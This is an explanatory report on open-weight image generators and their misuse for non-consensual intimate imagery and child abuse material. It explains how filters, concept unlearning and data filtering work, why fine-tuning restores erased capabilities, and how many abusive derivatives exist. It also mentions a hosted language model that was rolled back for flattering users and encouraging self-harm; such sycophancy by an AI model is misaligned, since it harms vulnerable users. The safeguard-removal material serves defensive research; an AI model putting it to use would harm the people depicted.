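# Layered defences for open-weight image models once built-in safeguards can be removed

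## What are open-weight image models, and where can a safeguard be placed?

An open-weight image model is a picture generator that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The download consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what picture the model produces for a given request. Such models became widely available in August 2022, when the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, and people now use them for illustration, advertising, animation and design. Some people also use them to make sexual images of children, or of real adults who never agreed to it. Developers can build protections into a model before release, but anyone who has the weights can remove them, so much of the protection depends on controls that other people apply outside the model.

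People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and training code, and that downloadable weights are enough to make a model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with weights, data and code and no limits on use. The three most open levels all include downloadable weights. A company can publish a model that it used to keep private, but it cannot recall one that it has published, because other people already have copies.

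### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models. *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes a new exception that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, software mixes random noise into a captioned picture, and the model estimates the noise that was added. The software compares this estimate with the actual noise, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous collection of pictures.

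Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, made the process much cheaper. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and producing 50,000 samples took about five days on a single data-centre processor. Rombach and colleagues first shrink each picture to a smaller grid of numbers that keeps what the eye notices. With a shrinking factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Training then looks for weights θ that make the following quantity small on average:

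‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the noise the software added, z_t is the grid after t steps' worth of noise, y is the caption in numerical form, and ε_θ is the model's estimate of the noise.

To make a new picture, the computer runs this in reverse:

1. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers.
2. The computer fills a small grid with pure random noise.
3. The model estimates the noise in the grid, and the program removes some of it. The prompt steers the estimate through cross-attention, a calculation that links each region of the emerging picture to the words that matter for it.
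4. The program repeats the third step, typically some tens of times, until a picture has formed.
5. A decoder expands the small grid into full-size pixels in a single pass.

Nothing in this loop checks what the picture shows. A developer can build a safeguard into the weights by leaving certain pictures out of the training data or by applying unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress a given kind of content. The developer can also add a filter, a separate program that reads the prompt before the loop starts or examines the picture after it ends. All of these count as built-in safeguards when they ship with the model.

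### Holding the weights and sending a request

A current example is the model announced in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which has 5.6 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 11.2 gigabytes, but a compressed build runs on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The RTX 4070, a consumer card, generates an image in under nine seconds. The company also runs the model on its own servers, where customers send in prompts and pay from $0.009 per image.

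The two routes can produce much the same picture, but they differ in who can intervene. On the server route, every prompt passes through the company's computers, so staff can refuse it, record it, suspend the customer or quickly change the model. On a home computer, the prompt stays on the user's machine. The user decides which software runs around the weights, including whether to run a filter, and the developer doesn't see the output.

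Two releases from 2022 show the difference between a hosted model and a downloadable one. According to Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, OpenAI released its image model DALL-E 2 through its own servers that April. OpenAI blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images, required registration and suspended suspicious accounts. Stable Diffusion 1.0 came out four months later as a download, with a licence, a user agreement and a filter in the accompanying software, all of which relied on the user's cooperation.

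Mistakes are also harder to correct in an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI language models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it published the model's weights.

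There are still solid reasons to publish weights. Tse and colleagues list several, including independent auditing, research that needs direct access to the weights, work on sensitive data that must stay on the premises, and adaptation to languages and trades that large companies neglect. Any control that applies to everyone who downloads a model also affects people who use it for these purposes.

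### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of someone who trains a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, so the result is as big as the original. Each new version of the Black Forest Labs model would take up another 11.2 gigabytes.

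A shortcut from research on language models removed this burden. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a name that stands for low-rank adaptation, started from the fact that a model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. Their method leaves each original matrix W untouched and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person doing the training chooses r, the rank, which is small. The correction needs only r × (d + k) numbers, compared with d × k for the full matrix. B starts as all zeros, so the correction starts at zero and grows during training.

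A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A correction of rank 16 has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 entries, which is 128 times fewer. At two bytes per entry, the correction takes up roughly a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 34 megabytes for the full matrix. The saving can be far larger across a whole model, since the trainer may correct only some of the matrices. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

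A LoRA adapter is the file that holds the A and B matrices. It can't produce images on its own. The user loads it alongside the base model it was trained for, and can remove it or swap it for another. The user can also add the correction to W permanently and save the result as a complete new model. A derivative is any modified version of a model, or any add-on file that changes what a model produces.

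Training an adapter for an image model takes little effort. Hawkins and colleagues found that some adapter makers reported using as few as 20 pictures, and that one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on consumer hardware. The method works the same way for a watercolour style as for a real person's face. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, 80% of the derivatives that Hawkins and colleagues identified as depicting real people carried the LoRA tag.

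### NCII and CSAM

Two kinds of abusive image recur in the debate over these models, and the law treats them differently. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) consists of sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts sexually explicit conduct involving children. Both terms cover generated images as well as photographs.

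Consent is central when an intimate image shows an adult. The American *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines it as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud or coercion. The Act calls a faked intimate image of an identifiable person a "digital forgery" if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one. According to the National Law Review, publishing a digital forgery of an adult is a crime under the Act only if the adult did not consent to publication, the adult had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, and the image is not a matter of public concern. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm.

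The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the Act's offences involving minors have no consent element, so a child's agreement does not excuse publishing an intimate image. The prosecution must instead show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire. CSAM was a crime in the United States well before the Act. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* explains that the Act extended protection to intimate images of minors that fall outside the legal definition of CSAM.

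A moderator often cannot tell whether a sexual image of an adult is NCII, because the image doesn't show whether the person consented. Moderators don't need to determine consent when an image plainly shows the sexual abuse of a child.

### From developer to viewer

Several other parties usually stand between the company that trains a model and the person who sees an abusive image. Kamachee and colleagues trace this chain for video generators, and it has the same structure for still images. A developer trains a model and uploads the weights to a model-hosting platform, a website where people share models and modified versions of them, called derivatives. Hugging Face and Civitai are the best known. Modifiers download the model, fine-tune it and upload the derivative, often to the same platform, where other modifiers may build on it. This cycle can repeat many times.

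Some people download a model or derivative and generate images privately. Others use a hosted service, which is a website, app or demo that runs a model for its users. These services let people with no technical skill use modified models. The images then spread through social media, forums, adult sites and private messages.

One organisation can have several roles in the chain. Black Forest Labs both develops models and operates a hosted service. Hugging Face distributes that company's weights and hosts a browser demo of the model. Civitai distributes models, displays pictures made with them and offers training. Kamachee and colleagues quote Civitai's own count that users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters there in 2024. A private user may also be modifier, operator and publisher. Casper and colleagues note that it becomes hard to establish who is accountable for a harm when so many parties are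 involved, often in different countries.

### Where a control can act

A safeguard can act before a model's release, during its distribution, during image generation, or after an image has left the user's machine. Publishing the weights changes who is in charge at each stage.

| Moment | What a control can act on | Who decides once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Training data, the weights, the accompanying filter, the decision to publish | The developer, but only for models it has yet to publish |
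| At distribution | Uploads, downloads and listings of models and derivatives | Each model-hosting platform, for the copies it holds |
| At generation | Prompts, uploaded photographs, finished images | The operator of a hosted service; on a private computer, the user alone |
| After the image leaves the user's machine | Posts, shared files, accounts | The sites where images spread, along with police, prosecutors and courts |

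The third row matters most for open weights. The developer of a closed model, or a business it has approved, runs every generation. But someone who wants an abusive image may run an open model entirely on their own computer, and then no one else can intervene after they download the model and before they share the image.

Five outside layers operate at these moments. Model-hosting platforms set rules about which models and derivatives people may upload, and remove those that break them. Operators of hosted services can screen prompts, photographs and results, and can block users who try to make abusive images. Marks of origin, such as a watermark (a hidden, machine-readable signal in the image) or a label in the file's metadata, give an image's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. In hash-matching, a site compares a perceptual hash of each upload with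 those of known abusive images. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone slightly alters the image. The law can punish people who make or publish abusive images and can place duties on companies. In the United States, for instance, the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces a rule that platforms must remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours.

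## Why do built-in safeguards not survive a download?

Once users have a model on their own computers, they can remove its filters, reverse unlearning and, with enough fine-tuning, teach it what its developer kept out of the training data. How hard a safeguard is to add or undo depends heavily on its type.

### The filter in the accompanying software

The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion 1.0 checked each finished picture and blocked those that appeared sexual. The filter was separate from the weights, so removing it did not change what the model could produce. Casper and colleagues consider such filters valuable to release alongside an open-weight model, but leave them out of their list of technical safeguards specific to open weights because anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

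On a home computer, such a filter is effectively a default setting. It spares some people unrequested sexual images but does almost nothing to stop someone who wants them.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning changes the weights themselves, which looks like a better place for a safeguard. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced an unlearning method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). ESD needs no training pictures, only a short description of the concept to erase, because it draws on what the model already knows about that concept. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes ESD's training objective as a central building block that many later methods reuse.

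Training starts with two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen, with its original weights θ*. The other, with weights θ, changes. For a partly denoised grid z_t, the frozen copy estimates the noise twice, once with the concept's name c as the prompt and once with no prompt at all. The difference between the two estimates is the direction in which the name pulls the picture. The other copy then learns to give the following answer when it receives the name:

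ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ← ε_θ*(z_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ*(z_t, t)]

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that, for one cell of the grid, the frozen copy estimates 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with the name, a difference of 0.2. With η = 1, the training target is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the name now lowers the estimate by as much as it used to raise it, which steers the picture away from the concept.

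The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a model in which

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c|x)^η

A picture x becomes less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept. Bayes' rule splits P(c|x) into the probability of the picture with the prompt and without it. The diffusion model's noise estimates are used in place of the slopes of those two probabilities, which gives the difference in square brackets above.

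Developers who erase a concept from a model can choose which weights to train. If they train only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt influences the image, the erasure takes effect mainly when the prompt names the concept. This suits erasing an artist's style. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues trained the other weights, because a model can produce a nude image from a prompt that never mentions nudity.

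Erasing a concept from a model takes little compute. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 training steps with one example per step. *Z-Erase* (2026), which adapts erasure to a newer type of image model, takes about 35 minutes per concept on a single graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes for plain fine-tuning.

### Why the capability is still there

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not circumvent their erasure even with access to the weights. Later experiments showed that users could, and the formula helps to explain why. It scores the model only on its noise estimates, not on what the model has stored, so training can succeed by changing the response to a request while leaving most of the underlying visual knowledge in place. The model learned that knowledge from an enormous collection of pictures, and a thousand small adjustments need not destroy it.

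Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, make the same point with information theory. Call the harmful input x, the model's intermediate calculations z and its final output y. Mutual information, written MI, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since the model computes y from z, the output can't reveal more about the input than the intermediate calculations do:

MI(x; z) ≥ MI(x; y)

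Training can remove nearly all information about a concept from a model's final image while leaving much of it in the earlier layers, where later fine-tuning can use it.

Concept-removal methods differ in how much of the concept they leave in the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes "guidance based avoidance", where the model is steered away from a concept it still holds, from "destruction based removal". *SAeUron* (2025) found that adversarial prompts made several unlearning methods much less effective, which suggested that the methods "primarily mask concepts instead of unlearning them". The paper promotes a rival method, so its evaluation was not fully independent.

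*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) measured how far erased concepts returned after fine-tuning, using scores where lower means better suppression. In a Stable Diffusion 2.1 model that used the ESD erasure method, fine-tuning raised the score for unsafe content from 0.155 to 0.780 and the score for a celebrity from 0.291 to 0.929, while the score for copyrighted content stayed at zero. Another method, which directly edits the weights that handle text, kept its celebrity score below 0.01 after fine-tuning, but it barely suppressed unsafe content, which scored 0.652 before fine-tuning and 0.715 after. Durability evidently varies with both the method and the concept, and neither method suppressed unsafe content well after fine-tuning.

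### How much retraining can a safeguard withstand?

Some researchers are now trying to make unlearning last. Their approach, called immunisation, changes a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress while harmless fine-tuning still works. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) describes the usual way to measure this in image models. Researchers fine-tune a protected and an unprotected model for the same number of steps, then compare the quality of the pictures they generate.

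GIFT, a method from Abdalla and colleagues, alternates between two kinds of update. The first uses the ordinary training loss on safe pictures to keep the model good at them. The second raises the model's error on harmful pictures and pushes its intermediate calculations for those pictures towards random noise. The push towards noise follows from the inequality above, since it targets the information inside the model as well as the output.

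Abdalla and colleagues tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For sexual content, they split 40 pornographic images between the defence and a simulated attack, then checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The GIFT model still produced noisy or failed images when prompted for sexual content, and it could still learn a harmless subject. An ESD model quickly began producing explicit content again. IMMA, an older immunisation method, also resisted the attack, but it damaged the model's ability to learn anything.

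The figure of 2,500 steps is therefore where the test stopped, and the protection might have failed soon afterwards or lasted much longer. Results for artistic styles look less clear-cut. GIFT blocked a Van Gogh style completely until about step 600. After that, the model began to produce near-copies of its training pictures, though it couldn't apply the style to a new subject. The ESD model had the style back by step 100. Abdalla and colleagues also protected against only one concept at a time, and warn that more sophisticated techniques could get around their method.

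Newer results are less encouraging. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunisation methods, not including GIFT, and found that protection often weakened badly or failed when the retraining differed from what the defenders had anticipated. A good score in a developer's own test may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the protection holds once other people download the model.

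Other researchers are studying what makes harmful fine-tuning slow. Training works like walking downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. The condition number describes how unevenly that surface curves, and a large value usually means slow progress. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which starts from language models, finds that a large condition number isn't enough, because the error can still fall quickly where the surface is steep. Its method also tries to leave the released model on a plateau, where each training step reduces the error only slightly. The paper assumes an attacker who can choose any training settings but has a limited budget. This framing seems right, since Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make the work onerous enough.

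### What 2,500 steps cost

A fine-tuning step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes one or a few examples. How long it takes depends on the model, the image size and the graphics card. At one second per step, 2,500 steps take about 42 minutes, and at four seconds they take less than three hours. The electricity costs little, and a person who already owns a suitable card needs no other equipment. Even if GIFT had failed immediately after its last test, the machine time would only have inconvenienced a determined user.

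The number of steps doesn't include other work that may matter more. Someone has to collect suitable pictures, learn the software, notice when a run has failed and try again. This may be enough to make a person who has never trained a model give up, though an experienced modifier will hardly notice it.

Removing a safeguard also takes the effort of only one person. If someone trains a derivative for 2,500 steps and a thousand people download it, that is 2.5 training steps per user, and none of the thousand has to train anything. A safeguard that withstands retraining makes the first working derivative harder to produce, but it doesn't make that derivative harder to copy. People can also use an unprotected model instead, if one meets their needs.

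### Leaving harmful pictures out of the training data

The third safeguard, and the earliest to be applied, is removing sexual pictures from the training data. This leaves less to suppress, and a user who wants the capability has to train it into the model instead of uncovering it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how much this achieves by training the same image model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, from none to 9.6%. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each version, nine-tenths of them from prompts meant to draw out unsafe content.

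When the training data contained no unsafe pictures, a safety classifier judged 16.6% of the output unsafe. That share rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 25.5% when 5% were, and 26.4% when 9.6% were. Three other classifiers gave different rates but much the same pattern. Most of the increase came from the first 5% of unsafe pictures, so a developer who filters carelessly loses much of the benefit.

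The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of about 8 million and into one of 1 million. The unsafe output was 20.6% with the larger collection and 26.2% with the smaller one. Nudity and sexual content were the categories most sensitive to the training data. Filtering had no measurable effect on picture quality, which weakens one common objection to it.

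But filtering left a good deal of unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues tried a much stricter filter that discarded a picture if any of four classifiers flagged it, and the rate of unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. When they trained on real photographs and web pictures, also filtered, instead of synthetic ones, the rate rose to 23.1%. Their explanation is that a model can combine harmless things it has learned into something harmful. A specially trained text encoder brought the rate down to 9.6%.

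Further training also reduced the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe. The cleanest model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It was still safer than the others after the same fine-tuning, but its lead over the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The fine-tuning was not intended to make the models less safe, so someone who modifies a model only to get prettier landscapes might also weaken a safeguard without knowing it.

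In these figures, "unsafe" covers violence, weapons and self-harm as well as sex, and the researchers could not legally train or test on CSAM. The lead author also works at Black Forest Labs, which supplied some of the computing power. Still, no other study here isolates the effect of the training data so well.

Evidence from language models suggests that how well the effects of filtering training data last depends on what the developer removes. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out a whole scientific or technical field can give lasting protection, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. Sexual imagery may be closer to the second group, because a few dozen pictures can teach an image model a lot. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers do not yet fully understand how filtering affects a diffusion model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

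### The Stable Diffusion comparison

Stability AI happened to provide a large natural experiment. It trained the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion on loosely filtered web data, which turned out to include some CSAM. For version 2.0, in November 2022, it removed adult content with an automatic filter. Kamachee and colleagues believe that it went back to training on sexual content with SDXL, released in July 2023. They counted the derivatives of each version on Civitai that carried a sexual-content tag:

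| Version | Derivatives tagged sexual | Ratio of sexual to other derivatives | Other derivatives implied by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

The second column shows that sexual derivatives fell about 199-fold from 1.x to 2.x, then rose again with SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues call the association with filtering strong, but add that changes in architecture or in the community's preferences may have contributed.

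The last column, calculated by dividing each count by its ratio, shows how much these other causes could matter. Ordinary derivatives also fell about 81-fold from version 1.x to 2.x. If people had made the same mix of derivatives for 2.x as for 1.x, there would have been about 456 sexual derivatives alongside the 930 ordinary ones. There were 186, about 2.5 times fewer. Most of the drop in sexual derivatives therefore reflects lower adoption, and only this 2.5-fold difference reflects a change in what people made with the model.

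The filtering may have caused the low adoption. Kamachee and colleagues quote a forum user who said that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which would have put off people with no interest in sexual pictures. The counts don't distinguish between these motives. People who rejected 2.x could also keep using 1.x, so a small number of sexual derivatives of 2.x doesn't mean that people made fewer overall.

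Gandikota and colleagues avoided the problem of popularity by giving the same 4,703 prompts to both models. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from the filtered 2.0. Two quite different measurements thus put the direct effect of this filter at around a factor of two, far below what the raw counts suggest.

The SDXL row is weaker evidence than it looks. SDXL's technical report gives no details about sexual content in the training data, so the main evidence that Stability AI relaxed its filtering is how people later used the model. That evidence includes the rebound itself, so explaining the rebound by relaxed filtering is partly circular.

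Version 2.0 also shows how much computation it takes to filter late. Gandikota and colleagues put its training at 150,000 hours of processor time, or 17 years on one processor. A developer who filters before the first training run avoids most of this computation, but one who discovers the problem afterwards must either retrain from scratch or use unlearning, which takes little computation but can be reversed by users.

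### What developers publish about their safeguards

Developers usually publish very little about whether their newer models have such safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues examined the technical reports and licences of ten popular open-weight video generators and found no mention of unlearning or any other training against tampering. They also found no reports of testing whether fine-tuning could restore sexual capabilities, which is the most important test for a downloadable model. One report, for Nvidia's Cosmos, described attempts to make the model produce sexual content. Five licences prohibited NCII, but developers can't easily enforce a licence against users they can't see.

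Only one developer, Alibaba, published anything about filtering sexual material out of the training data, and that was a single sentence in its report on Wan 2.1. Wan nevertheless became the leading open model for sexual video. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for the ten models, Wan accounted for 40% of the results in sexual forums and 16% in general ones. The filter may have been too lenient, or people who modified the model may have put back what it removed. Outsiders can't tell without more details from Alibaba.

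Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering and testing but not how much. The researchers read only English-language documents, and some developers may have done more than they reported. Without fuller reporting, a platform or business choosing between two models can't tell which is safer, and researchers can't learn which measures worked.

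### Do derivatives always lose their safeguards?

Direct testing can fill part of this gap. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face in July 2026, using three kinds of adversarial prompts. They found that automatic detectors, used alone, greatly exaggerated the danger. A detector may flag an image that is garbled or doesn't match the request, so they also checked whether each image was plausible and matched the prompt's meaning.

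By this stricter measure, many models kept a fair degree of safety even without an added safeguard, so modifying a model doesn't automatically make it a tool for abuse. This fits the results of Friedrich and colleagues, in which ordinary fine-tuning reduced the benefit of clean data but didn't remove it.

Han and colleagues also found a group of high-risk models. Some openly advertised sexual content, while others looked harmless until the researchers tested them and reported the worst cases to Hugging Face. Someone who wants abusive pictures needs only one unsafe model, so it makes little difference to them that the average model is safe. The safe majority matters more to everyone else, including a small business that picks a derivative for its website and doesn't want to produce nudes.

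### What built-in measures still buy

Each measure helps with a different kind of user. A software filter mainly prevents accidents. Clean training data does little for people who make innocent requests. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, harmless prompts led to unsafe pictures about 1% of the time whether or not the training data had contained unsafe material. Clean data helps when someone asks for harmful content and doesn't know how to retrain a model. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make NCII are minors with few technical skills, so this group is worth stopping, and some added difficulty may be enough to stop them.

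Unlearning is a second barrier for the same group, and it is easy to add. If researchers can make it last, it will also slow down people who modify the model, but the 2026 results give developers no good reason to rely on it yet. Hosted services benefit too, because a safeguard inside a hosted model stays in place until the operator removes it.

All of these benefits shrink when users can find a ready-made derivative with a single search. People also still have Stable Diffusion 1.x on their computers, and they will switch to a safer successor only if it is good enough to make them want to.

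## What does the record of harmful derivatives show?

Researchers have counted tens of thousands of derivatives made to depict real people, mostly women. Most of these derivatives were on Civitai. Child-protection organisations separately count abusive images and reports about them. Those figures are rising steeply, but they rarely show which model produced an image.

### Models of real people

Wei, Zhu and colleagues published an early study of Civitai in 2024, *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*. They found that people who made abusive models and images often became more prominent on the site, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Wagner and Cetinic add that sexual images drew more engagement than others, which gave makers a social reward for producing them.

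Hawkins and colleagues then tried to count the models themselves. They collected every model on Civitai up to December 2024 that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. A narrower search of Hugging Face added about 200, for a total of almost 35,000.

Uploads were still accelerating when the count ended, with nearly 2,400 new models in December 2024. The pace had jumped that August, when Black Forest Labs released its first Flux model. Some of the "celebrities" had little fame. More than 1,100 of the models carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

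Wagner and Cetinic provide a cross-check using a different label, a flag for identifiable people, which they found on 33,804 of Civitai's 221,304 adapters in January 2025, or about 15%. The two totals differ by less than 2%, but both depend on labels, so neither would include a model whose maker had hidden its subject.

Wagner and Cetinic also estimated how many different people these models depict. They used software to extract names from the file names and three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two of the three models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender. After merging duplicates, they counted 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The count would leave out private people, such as a classmate or former partner,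 because a language model can't recognise someone with no public record.

### Where the 96% comes from

The often-quoted figure that 96% of these models target women comes from a smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues gathered 15,349 models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out rarely downloaded ones and plain copies of the base models. They read each name and description, then judged whether the model was meant to depict an identifiable person and whether that person appeared to be a woman or a man.

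Of the 2,083 models placed in this group, 2,008 (96.4%) depicted women. (The separate rows for the two model families add up to 2,081 and 2,006, which also gives 96.4%.) Among the 100 most downloaded models with the celebrity tag, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Labelling errors could hardly explain such a large imbalance.

Models of real people made up 29% of Flux derivatives in this sample, compared with 7% for Stable Diffusion, and the share among Flux adapters on Civitai reached 44% in December 2024. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to Flux's better pictures and cheaper customisation, which ordinary users also want from a new model.

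### How many are meant for sexual images?

A model of a real person isn't necessarily a tool for making NCII. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they inferred the makers' intentions from names, tags and descriptions. Of the 34,439 models, 4,998 (14.5%) had a tag suggesting sex appeal, but only 77 had a tag for nudity. In the hand-labelled sample, 257 models of real people were also labelled sexual, usually because the person depicted worked in adult entertainment.

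The real share is probably higher, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people and makers had good reason to keep any mention of them out of a listing. The maker's intention matters less than it seems, since a face adapter works with any compatible base model, including one that someone else made for sexual images.

Some adapter files still contain the captions used in training, and Wagner and Cetinic searched for these in the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai. Among the models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6% had words that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. Most trainers had used automatic captioning software with a vocabulary taken from an anime image board, so some of these words may describe drawings, but it is still worrying to find them in popular files on a mainstream site.

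### A wider count in 2026

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, extended the search to eight platforms and to May 2026. They searched with keywords drawn from the platforms' rules, then used a language model to classify each result from its title, tags, description and sample pictures. They identified 23,947 models advertised for uses that at least one platform prohibits or restricts. Of these, 76% were advertised for sexual content and 38% for copyrighted or trademarked material, with some overlap. The total includes 1,105 models advertised for sexual content involving minors and 935 for depictions of real people.

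Wang and colleagues call their count of 23,947 abusive models a lower bound because their keywords would miss disguised models. But they counted versions and copies separately, and platforms had copied 9,760 of the models from elsewhere, so the figure is not the number of distinct models. Their definition of abusive also takes in a good deal of legal adult material because some platforms restrict it. When two experts checked a sample, the classifier's precision was 88%.

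Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag, while Wang and colleagues used a limited list of keywords, so the figure of 935 does not mean that most of the earlier models of real people have disappeared. Civitai also banned models of real people in May 2025, between the two counts, but downloaded copies remain.

Unlike the earlier researchers, Wang and colleagues ran some of the models, giving harmful prompts to 170 derivatives and 18 base models. An automatic judge scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. On prompts that matched the derivatives' advertised purpose, the derivatives averaged 3.42 and the base models 3.07. This modest difference suggests that many base models already produce harmful pictures on request. But the averages cover violence, drugs and other subjects as well as sex, so they can't show how much an adapter adds when someone wants pictures of a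 particular woman, whose face the base model may never have learned.

### Sexual video

Kamachee and colleagues measured how often people mention or use ten open-weight video model families, the same ones whose safety reports they had examined. Each family had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They looked at over 50 websites, apps and chat groups and kept the few that let them count search results: Civitai, an archive of Civitai models, and six Reddit forums, three general and three sexual. They searched for each family by name and calculated its share of the results. On Civitai and the archive, they separated sexual derivatives from others by searching with the site's content filter on and off.

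| Model family | General forums | Sexual forums | Other derivatives | Sexual derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| The other six | 40.7% | 7.9% | 23.8% | 8.5% |

Two model families account for 86% of the results in the sexual forums, and two account for 78% of the sexual derivatives, with only Wan in both pairs. Much of this concentration reflects general popularity, since Wan also led among non-sexual derivatives. In a separate search for finished videos on Civitai, Wan had 91% of the non-sexual results and 94% of the sexual ones.

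Kamachee and colleagues name all four families in the table as disproportionately used for sexual content. Only Wan accounted for a larger share of sexual results than of other results on every measure, while the other three did so on one measure each. The evidence that a few models dominate is therefore stronger than the evidence that particular models attract more sexual use than their popularity would predict.

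Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the method. They counted all sexual content and assumed that it tracks NCII, because searching for NCII itself would raise legal and ethical problems. The assumption would fail if people used one model mostly for cartoon characters and another for real women. The researchers saw no sign of such a split among these ten models, but that was an impression from browsing. A forum search also counts a complaint about a model the same way as a video made with it.

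### Reports of child sexual abuse

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child exploitation from the public and online companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025, the latest full year. That is a 14-fold rise followed by a sixfold one. About 2% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 involved generative AI, based on the total of 21.3 million in NCMEC's *The work never stops* (2026).

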